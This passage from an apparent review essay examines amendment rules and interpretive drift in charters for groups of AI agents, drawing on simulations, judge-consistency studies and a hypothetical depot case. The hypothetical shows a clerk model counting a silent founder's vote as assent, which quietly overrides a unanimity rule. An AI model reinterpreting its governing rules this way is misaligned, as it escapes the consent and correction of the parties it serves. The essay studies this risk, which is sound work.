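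Every ten turns, each agent in the voting groups could propose up to two amendments, each adding, modifying or repealing a rule. The agents then voted without debate. An amendment passed if it received more yes than no votes, so one yes and five abstentions would have been enough. A unanimity rule would have to specify whether an abstention blocks a decision, a question the Security Council settled through practice. It would also have to specify whether an agent that crashes or fails to answer counts as refusing.

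The experiments used three environments. The first was a gridworld much like the earlier one but with 80 turns. The second was a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their income to put into a shared pool. The third was a market where agents traded goods in pairs without knowing one another's goals. The scores below are averages over ten runs.

| Environment | No constitution | Amended by the agents | Evolved and fixed |
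|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved text did best by a wide margin in the first two environments. The public goods game was the only environment where the agents' own amendments clearly did better than having no constitution. Their advantage in the gridworld could be due to chance, and none of the differences in trading was statistically significant. The gridworld scores aren't comparable with Kumar and colleagues' 0.556, because no agent survived all 80 turns.

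The agents did revise rules they had adopted earlier. In one gridworld run, according to its final text, they cut the penalty for missing a contribution target from 10% of an agent's share of resources to 5%. But they could not amend the voting procedure, which was fixed in the program that ran the experiment and was not part of their text. If they had adopted a rule requiring unanimity, the program would presumably have kept counting majorities.

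In the public goods game, each player receives ten tokens a round. The program multiplies the players' contributions to a shared pool by 1.5 and divides the result equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping its own tokens. The evolved constitution required agents to contribute all ten tokens and to spend a token punishing any player who gave less. The researchers then reran the game with lower multipliers. At 0.75, every contribution reduces the group's total, but the evolved constitution still required agents to contribute everything.

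| Multiplier | No constitution | Amended by the agents | Evolved and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The multiplier, which set the agents' incentives, stayed the same throughout each run, and the agents knew its value when they started from a blank page. They never had to repair a text that had gone out of date, so the experiment does not show that a charter its members can amend will adapt where a frozen one fails. At a multiplier of 0.75, agents with no rules scored almost as well as those that voted.

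Niranjani and colleagues stress that in 30 runs, no group of voting agents proposed costly punishment, in which an agent pays to reduce another's wealth. They suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. But 29 of the 30 groups adopted administrative penalties, such as automatic deductions for contributing too little. Nothing in the simulation enforced these deductions, so the groups seem more mistaken about who would carry out the punishment than reluctant to punish.

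Under a unanimity rule, every agent still in the game would have to vote for an amendment. The Overseer would therefore make amendment easier each time it removed a voter. If each agent independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, six would all agree 53% of the time and two would both agree 81% of the time. An operator could also make amendment easier by switching off an agent that refused, an option UN members don't have when one of them holds out.

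The voting instructions told each agent to consider whether an amendment would improve the society's stability and cooperation, but not whether the agent itself would lose by it. Unanimity gives members a veto mainly so that they can protect their own interests. An experiment on vetoes would need agents with interests of their own, or agents representing people who have them, and instructions that let the agents vote based on those interests.

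### Teams that edit a constitution file

Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, studied teams of AI agents that answer research questions on the web, analyse large codebases and extract figures from documents. Each team has a chairman, several specialized agents and a constitution of team-wide rules. After a batch of tasks, the team can revise those rules, rewrite agents' instructions, and add or remove roles. Who may propose a revision, and who decides on it, depends on how the researchers organized the team.

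| Condition | Who may propose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every agent | Nobody, as all proposals stand |
| Collaboration | Every agent | A count of teammates' reviews |
| Conformity | The chairman | The chairman |
| Competition | The chairman | The chairman, after reading reviews |

With no social structure, any single agent can change the constitution, which is the opposite extreme from unanimity. Under collaboration, a proposal passes unless more reviews oppose it than support it, so a tie passes, though it would have failed in Niranjani and colleagues' experiment. Under competition, the agent with the best score becomes the next chairman.

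Two further limits apply in every condition. The program discards any proposal to remove the chairman, so the chairman's position is completely entrenched. It also tests all of a round's surviving revisions together on 20 problems held back for the purpose. If the revised team does clearly worse, the program reverses all of them, even any that the team agreed on unanimously. For example, if the old team solves ten problems, the revisions stand only if the new one solves at least nine.

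In one set of runs, a team of equally strong agents solved 63.0% of its programming tasks before any revisions. Under conformity, the chairman decides alone. The chairman, who planned the work, wrote a rule that the planner also implements it. Within two rounds the team had removed its developer, and its success rate rose to 87.2%. A member state in the developer's position would have vetoed that amendment, though the experiment gives no reason to think an agent would try to keep its job. The chairman's power to decide alone doesn't seem essential to the result, since under collaboration the work also ended up with a single agent and the team solved 82.8%.

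No decision rule was best overall. The 87.2% came from a team whose agents learned by rewriting their notes on useful skills. When the same kind of team learned from stored memories instead, conformity did worst of the four conditions, at 56.2%, and competition did best, at 83.5%.

Hwang and colleagues show that teams can amend their own rules while doing useful work, and that the organization around those amendments can make a large difference. They didn't set out to isolate the amendment rule. Each condition also changed what agents could read about one another, how much they shared and, under competition, who led the team. The teams revised much besides the constitution, and the researchers ran the revision process only once per condition because of its cost. A gap between the collaboration and conformity conditions therefore doesn't show how much counting votes contributed.

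### Choosing how hard each rule is to amend

The experiments apply a single procedure to every rule in the text. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026), a research agenda, proposes varying the procedure. It concerns agents that control heating, advise on renovation or manage energy use in buildings. These agents come from different vendors and act for people whose interests partly conflict, such as occupants, owners and regulators.

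Ghoroghi defines a constitution for such agents as a list of higher-order rules that software can read and enforce. The rules bind every agent admitted to the building, whoever made it. They govern how the parties create, amend and repeal ordinary rules, such as tariffs, temperature ranges and access rights, and are harder to amend than the ordinary rules. A separate system, a computer model of the building's physics, enforces the rules by blocking forbidden commands before they reach equipment such as the boiler, rather than by fining the agents that issue them.

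The designer therefore chooses how entrenched each rule is by deciding which level it belongs on and how hard it should be to amend rules at that level. Ghoroghi applies Buchanan and Tullock's argument about choosing rules under uncertainty to buildings, where uncertainty is severe because a renovation may have to pay off over 25 years of unknown energy prices, climate and regulation. The parties need to revise some rules easily as conditions change and to protect other rules from a temporary majority. According to Ghoroghi, existing frameworks for governing agents can represent different levels but have no theory of which level each rule belongs on.

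For example, the households in a block of twenty flats might require eleven votes to change the normal temperature range, fifteen to change who can see data on when people are at home, and all twenty to lower the minimum winter temperature. If eleven votes could lower the minimum, eleven households could save money by leaving a sick neighbour cold. Requiring all twenty votes to change the normal range would let one household keep a range that no longer suited the climate.

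In such a building, the consent that counts under a unanimity rule is that of the people the agents represent. An agent's yes vote is only evidence of what its household wants, and it may be poor evidence if the household never heard of the proposal. A landlord who supplied the agents for twelve flats might also control their twelve votes. The other eight households would then have only their veto to protect them, because the landlord could decide alone under majority rule.

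An amendment also needs the cooperation of whoever updates the enforcement system's physical model. If all twenty households lower the minimum but nobody updates the model, the old limit still applies. Ghoroghi acknowledges that the model will contain errors, and lists two open questions about it: who audits it, and what recourse people have when it wrongly blocks a command. The paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't test any of this, and it doesn't propose a threshold for any level.

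### Ten agents and ten copies

Unanimity protects a group best when its members judge separately. If ten agents vote independently on a sound amendment and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, all ten agree with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each has a 30% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful amendment, all ten accept it with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

Ten copies of one model with the same instructions and information may vote the same way almost every time. In the extreme case, all ten votes are always identical.

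| Ten voters | Votes needed | Sound amendment passes | Harmful amendment passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 6 | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Independent agents | 10 | 35% | 0.0006% |
| Copies voting as one | 6 or 10 | 90% | 30% |

Moving from a majority to a unanimity rule blocks most sound amendments and nearly all harmful ones when the voting agents are independent. It changes nothing if they are copies that vote as one, because ten identical votes reflect no more judgement than one. A unanimous vote by copies looks reassuring in the record but gives very little protection, since wording that misled one copy would probably mislead all ten.

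Real copies probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and the 90% figure could arise in two ways. The model might approve nine amendments out of ten, with every copy giving the same answer about each one, in which case all ten approve about 90% of the time. Or the model's answer to the same question might vary at random, with one reply in ten a refusal. The votes are then independent, and the chance of unanimity falls back to 35%. Because these refusals are random, they aren't evidence that the amendment would harm anyone, and they block good amendments as often as bad ones. An operator can distinguish the two cases by putting the same amendment to one copy many times.

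Copies can also disagree for better reasons. The six agents in Niranjani and colleagues' groups all ran the same model, but they belonged to different teams and had different wealth or contributions. Copies that represent different households, or that have read different documents, may likewise vote differently. Using different models may also help. If five of the ten agents were copies of one model and five of another, and each model's copies voted as one, the harmful amendment would pass unanimously 9% of the time instead of 30%, assuming the two models' mistakes were independent. Those mistakes may not be independent, since developers often train on similar data. A charter that relies on unanimity should count separate sources of judgement, because there may be far fewer of them than there are agents.

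### The comparison still to be made

None of these four papers compares unanimity with majority amendment among agents. Kumar and colleagues gave the agents no vote, Niranjani and colleagues used only one threshold, Hwang and colleagues varied the decision rule along with many other factors, and Ghoroghi ran no experiment.

The public goods game could be adapted to compare majority and unanimous voting on amendments. Some groups would keep majority rule, while others would require every surviving agent to agree. The researchers would lower the multiplier halfway through a run, so that rules that had worked began to do harm, and count how many rounds each group took to repeal them. They would need to repeat the test with different models in the same group, because six copies of one model might adopt nearly the same amendments under either voting rule.

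## Whether agent charters would change outside their amendment rules

An amendment rule protects only a charter's text, whether the members are states or AI agents. The argument that an agent charter would also change in other ways has four premises:

1. The text leaves some cases open.
2. New cases keep arriving.
3. Reading the text differently is cheaper than amending it.
4. Nobody with authority restores the old reading.

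If all four premises are true, the rules the agents follow will change while the charter's text stays the same. The premises describe the UN fairly well. For agents, the first two are easy to support, but whether the other two hold depends on who runs the agents.

### Open cases and new ones

Even a long, detailed text leaves many questions unanswered. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. They generated user requests in which two legitimate values conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.

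Three models from different developers read the whole document and judged whether OpenAI models' answers to such requests complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and their kappa was 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of the disagreement arose because the judges read the same principles differently. The researchers had looked for difficult requests, so judges would probably agree more often in ordinary use, but the hard cases are the ones a charter's members would argue about.

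Agents used outside the laboratory will almost certainly meet cases their charter does not anticipate. A charter for agents that buy office supplies may require approval for any "purchase", and a supplier may then start offering free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. The agents would have to decide whether a trial is a purchase before anyone could amend the charter.

### Who can amend and who is watching

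A single operator can rewrite a shared file of rules in minutes, so it has little reason to reinterpret the old wording. When several companies share a charter and each has a veto, amending it may be as hard as amending a treaty, and reinterpreting it is much easier.

A rule in an agent charter can change without anyone wanting it to, but this comparison assumes that somebody does. A company may switch to a newer model because it is faster, and the new model may interpret a clause differently. An easy amendment process doesn't prevent that kind of change.

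Agents are also more likely than states to have someone above them who can restore an old reading of their charter. According to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), agents form a society only if they operate under rules that a platform or similar system imposes on them. Nobody can overrule the UN Security Council's reading of its charter, but the company that runs such a platform could immediately overrule a new reading by agents if it noticed the change and objected to it.

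Some open platforms show little sign of anyone doing this. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined the network of independently run agents around the OpenClaw software. The network includes Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered agents, about 12% of them active during one study. Other researchers had already reported norms forming there. Ruan used a sociological theory to list 64 functions that a lasting society needs, and found public evidence of at most 19% of them. That share depends heavily on the theory and on yes-or-no judgements, and Ruan gives a range of 17% to 30%. The broader finding, that the network has a lot of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, is more convincing than the exact figure.

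The four premises therefore fit best when several companies share a charter, each can veto amendments, and none is responsible for checking how the agents apply the text.

### Replacing a model replaces the interpreter

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested how much models differ in applying a fixed text. They adapted 56 rules from a constitution for Claude and took 1,000 real conversations between people and a chatbot. Five models then judged the chatbot's responses against one rule at a time.

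For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One of the two required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

These results overstate how much rulings would change if an operator replaced one model with another. Suppose each of the five models independently departs from the usual reading of a rule in 13% of cases. At least one model would then depart from it in 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%, of cases. But two given models would disagree in only 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 23%, of cases, so replacing one with the other would still change nearly a quarter of the rulings without any amendment to the text.

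The models differ partly because some read rules more broadly than others. A rule against "harm" can be read to cover only physical injury, or to include hurt feelings and damaged reputations. All five models tended towards broad readings on average, but for a few rules most of them gave a narrow reading. He and colleagues also gave the models instructions for interpreting the rules, based on those that lawyers use, such as keeping to the narrow meaning of the words. On the five most disputed rules, these instructions generally reduced disagreement but did not end it, and some helped with one rule but not another.

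Two versions of the same model can differ as well. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of three models the same instructions for scoring research proposals. Between 37% and 59% of the top 30% of proposals by score changed with the version. Part of this was noise, because a single version also changes its selection when it scores the same proposals twice. Beyond that noise, changing the version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

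The direction of the change was hard to predict. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one, while the new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Giving both versions the same background facts did not eliminate the difference. The percentages may not apply to charters, because the models were scoring the quality of proposals rather than applying a charter's clauses.

An operator may not know that the model interpreting the charter has changed. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how leading models apply rules with exceptions, models sometimes change under the same name without announcement.

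A court usually changes its judges one or two at a time, and the newcomers work with colleagues who remember the earlier cases. If every agent in a group runs the same model, an update replaces all the charter's interpreters at once. After that, only an agent with a record of earlier rulings could insist on the old reading.

### Amendments that change other rules

A model's reading of a clause also depends on the clauses around it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that told a parent melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it judged this answer against a single rule on regulated advice, but none when it judged the answer against a full set of rules that included that one.

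Liao and colleagues tested six models on 500 conversations, using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. Depending on the model, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when the model saw them together, and almost all the differences were towards leniency. All six were also less likely to find a violation of a safety rule against pursuing objectives nobody had given the agent.

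The researchers also compared each model's verdict on a whole set of rules with its separate verdicts on the individual rules. These conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of that increase comes simply from having more rules. A model that wrongly reports a violation of each rule 1% of the time will report at least one false violation among 57 rules in about 44% of conversations. The rule-by-rule comparison avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that context matters.

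Even moving text around can change the outcome. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that gathering a policy's exceptions at the front, without changing their content, reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal rate of variation.

These results are a problem for a charter with a strict amendment rule. Suppose a group can amend its safety clause only by unanimous vote but can add ordinary clauses by majority vote. Ten new clauses about invoices could make the agents more lenient about safety, even though nobody proposed that change and no member had a chance to veto it.

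### Conventions that nobody wrote

Agents can also develop shared rules through repeated practice. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a game played by random pairs of agents from a population of 24. Both agents chose a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games, but its instructions didn't mention a wider group. With each of four models, the whole population still settled on one letter. Populations of up to 200 agents did too.

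The researchers then tested how stable these conventions were in games with only two letters. They let a population settle on one letter, then added agents that always chose the other. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole population ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In populations running Llama 3.1, some conventions collapsed without any added agents. Replacing a model could therefore affect how easily a group's practices change, as well as how the group reads the text.

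Other simulations have produced more substantive conventions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that developed metanorms, or norms about enforcing other norms, purely by talking to each other. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents in a simulated world could leave written objects for others to find. One object contained the instruction "All beings must report to (0,6)", a location on the map. If agents treat such notices as authoritative, a group could end up with a second set of rules that never went through the amendment procedure.

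Agents can behave alike without accepting the same rule. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had twelve agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds and, after each round, privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what contribution was socially acceptable, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the version with group discussion and a choice of partners, the spread of answers fell from 0.99 to 0.13 for what was typical, but only from 1.04 to 0.37 for what was acceptable. A charter's accepted rule depends on agreement about what agents ought to do, which formed more slowly than agreement about what they typically did.

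None of these experiments set a convention against a written rule. No text told the agents which letter to choose, so the results apply most directly to matters that a charter doesn't address. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites assessments that language models behave inconsistently and with bias in social simulations, and it uses simpler simulated agents instead. Many of the experiments also used small or older models, and the models that companies deploy now may act differently.

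### Rules among a few agents

There seems to be no published experiment in which some members of a group of agents failed to amend a charter and then negotiated a separate agreement among themselves. The closest evidence is about conventions that hold in only part of a group.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran a similar letter game 432 times with 16 agents, each connected to only three others. In tightly clustered networks, different clusters tended to settle on different letters. Pairs still matched about nine times in ten, because most agents were playing within their own cluster. Measuring only how often pairs agreed would have missed the split.

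These clusters had separate rules because they rarely met, whereas the parties to the Fiscal Compact chose to leave others out. Companies often divide agents into teams that mostly talk among themselves, so those teams could also come to interpret a shared charter differently.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also provide evidence that models don't always differ much. They took 240 decisions made by Gemini 2.0 Flash and gave two other models the same histories. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice 95% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 94%. This doesn't conflict with the results of He and colleagues, because working out which letter a partner will choose is much easier than working out what "harm" covers.

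### A founder stops answering

A hypothetical case shows how interpretation and practice could work together. Five haulage companies share a depot, and each runs an agent. The agents' charter requires "the concurring votes of the five founding agents" to change the loading schedule or to amend the charter. A separate language model acts as clerk, collecting the votes, announcing the results and keeping a record.

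The clause is fragile even in normal operation. If each agent independently fails to reply 2% of the time, at least one of the five will be silent in about 10% of votes (1 − 0.98⁵).

In March the fifth company moves to a new hosting provider and its agent stops answering. Two proposals fail because that agent's vote is missing. When a flood then closes a loading bay, the other four agents vote for an emergency schedule, and the clerk declares it adopted because nobody objected. The rule hasn't changed yet, since the agents have only dealt with an emergency.

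The clerk consults its record before each vote. In April it finds the flood decision and applies the same method to a routine change. The four active agents get the schedule they voted for and don't complain. Some experimental evidence supports this step. In one of Ashery and colleagues' tests, an agent whose first choice had succeeded made the same choice again more than 99% of the time. By June the clerk has adopted thirty schedules with four votes each.

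In July the second company's agent withholds its vote to block a night shift, and the clerk counts its silence as assent. The company protests and quotes the charter, but the others point to the thirty earlier decisions in which its own agent took part, and the night shift goes ahead. In August the agent votes no on another proposal, which fails. The four active founders now follow a settled rule that a founder that wants to stop a proposal has to vote against it, although the charter still requires five concurring votes.

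The fifth agent returns in September, and its company claims that every schedule since March is void. It has a better case than the second company had, because its agent didn't know about the practice and could not have responded. Under treaty law, a party's silence counts only when the circumstances call for a reaction. The agent's absence is also closer to a permanent member staying away from the Security Council than to one abstaining, and the effect of staying away is less settled. But the lorries left long ago, so the company can gain little beyond a return to the old rule. It may not pursue the claim, because its agent can now block any proposal by voting no.

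The new reading is much more dangerous if the clerk applies it to amendments, which require the same five votes. Four companies could then rewrite the charter while the fifth agent was offline. The unanimity rule would lose most of its force without anyone voting to remove it. The International Maritime Organization also treats silence as acceptance for some amendments, but under a written rule that sets a deadline for objections.

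### Software, logs and cheap amendment

Agents' rules may drift less, partly because software can enforce them. If an ordinary program had counted the votes at the depot, four would not have been enough. *Confidently Wrong* describes a system in which language models help turn legislation into formal rules, experts test the results, and a conventional program then applies them. Changing the model later does not affect the program's decisions. Older agent systems worked similarly, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts their explicitly programmed rules with the ambiguity of natural language.

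This answer is strong for rules about numbers, deadlines and lists of members, but weaker for rules that use words like "emergency". A program can apply a lower threshold in emergencies, but someone or something has to classify a flood as an emergency first. In a group of agents, a language model will often do this. Enforcement can also go wrong without any change in the rules. Ghoroghi notes that the sensors behind a building's enforcement system can drift. If a thermometer reads one degree too high, a system that enforces a minimum of 18 degrees will accept an actual temperature of 17.

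Complete logs are another reason. Historians have to piece together how governments voted and why, whereas an operator can store every message an agent sends. But a log helps only if somebody compares new rulings with old ones. It may also omit the cause of a change, since a model can change while its recorded name stays the same. At the depot, the clerk even used the log as a source of precedents, which helped the new rule spread.

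The strongest reason is that an operator can often amend the rules easily. If one company had run all five agents, it could have removed the silent founder from the list in March, and the clerk would have had no reason to reinterpret the clause. Easy amendment therefore removes much of the incentive to reinterpret rules deliberately. It doesn't stop a new model from reading the rules differently, and frequent additions to the text may change how agents read the older rules. Easy amendment is also unavailable to an operator that needs the consent of others who share its charter.

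### A test for drift

Researchers have observed that models interpret the same rule differently, that a new version of a model can change its verdicts, and that agents form conventions nobody wrote. They haven't shown that a group of agents will give a charter's clause a new meaning and hold each other to it. The claim that a blocked amendment would lead agents to do this is inferred from how states behave, and even for states, nobody has properly isolated the effect of the amendment rule.

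An experiment could test this directly by keeping a charter's text fixed, putting the same cases to the group at intervals and counting how many rulings changed. The cases should include some that the text clearly settles and some that it leaves open.

Researchers would first have to measure noise, because a model can give different answers to the same question on the same day. Suppose a group rules on 200 cases in January, and 14 rulings change when the researchers immediately repeat the exercise. In April, 40 rulings differ from the original ones. That is 26 more than in the immediate repeat, or 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The group has become more lenient if nearly all 40 rulings went from "forbidden" to "allowed", and less predictable if they changed equally in both directions.

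Comparing four versions of the group would help to identify the cause.

| | Memory cleared | Memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Noise | Noise and practice |
| New model | Noise and a new interpreter | Noise, practice and a new interpreter |

The researchers would need models whose weights they can store, since a provider might otherwise change the original model during the experiment. They should also question copies of the agents and then delete the copies, because being questioned may affect how an agent behaves. When Muralidharan and colleagues asked agents about their expectations and included the answers in later instructions, average contributions rose by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of ten.

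A group may change its rulings without accepting a new rule. To tell the difference, the researchers could add an agent that insists on the old reading. If the others overrule it and give a consistent reason, they probably have a new rule. If they give in as soon as it quotes the text, they had only become careless. The researchers could also require unanimity to amend the charter in some groups and a majority in others, to see whether the harder amendment rule leads to more drift.

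### What designers could do

Dividing a charter into tiers, with a different amendment threshold for each, gives members less reason to stretch its wording. The depot's founders could have required five votes to change their voting rights but only four to suspend an agent that had not answered for two weeks. Four of them could then have suspended the silent founder openly. Somebody still has to decide which tier a proposal belongs to, and members that want a change will argue for the tier with the lower threshold. Tiers also can't stop a new model from interpreting the top tier differently.

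Expiry dates work better for interpretations than for the charter itself. If the clerk's emergency ruling had lapsed after 30 days, the founders would have had to decide whether to renew it. The renewal vote would need careful design, because the silent founder would block it if it required all five votes, and the new reading could last indefinitely if it required four. An expiry date on the whole charter is riskier, because a failed renewal vote could leave the agents without any rules.

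A published record of interpretations would give a new model the earlier rulings that it would otherwise lack. He et al. point out that courts have precedents and legislative history to limit disagreement, while the usual methods of training models on written principles have nothing comparable. But a record preserves mistakes as well as good rulings, so each entry should state which members accepted the interpretation and whether any were absent. The record should also be short, given how much the surrounding text affected the models Liao et al. tested. They found that rewriting a set of rules to make the connections between them explicit reduced inconsistency, so members may sometimes do better to clarify the charter than to add another ruling.

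Scheduled reviews take little effort, but reviewers need to check for drift from the charter's text. Niranjani and colleagues told agents in their voting experiment to look for unhelpful rules, gaps and possible improvements. They did not ask the agents whether the group still followed its text. Reviewers checking for drift would compare recent rulings with earlier ones on the same cases.

The best time for such a review is before a new model replaces the old one, since a change of model can alter many readings at once. Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge on a fixed set of examples, using about 200 calls, before it scores anything important. Few operators would find this expensive. If the rulings differ, the members can keep the old model, give the new one the earlier rulings, or amend the charter. The charter should also specify which model's reading applies while they decide, because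 otherwise the new model's reading will apply by default.
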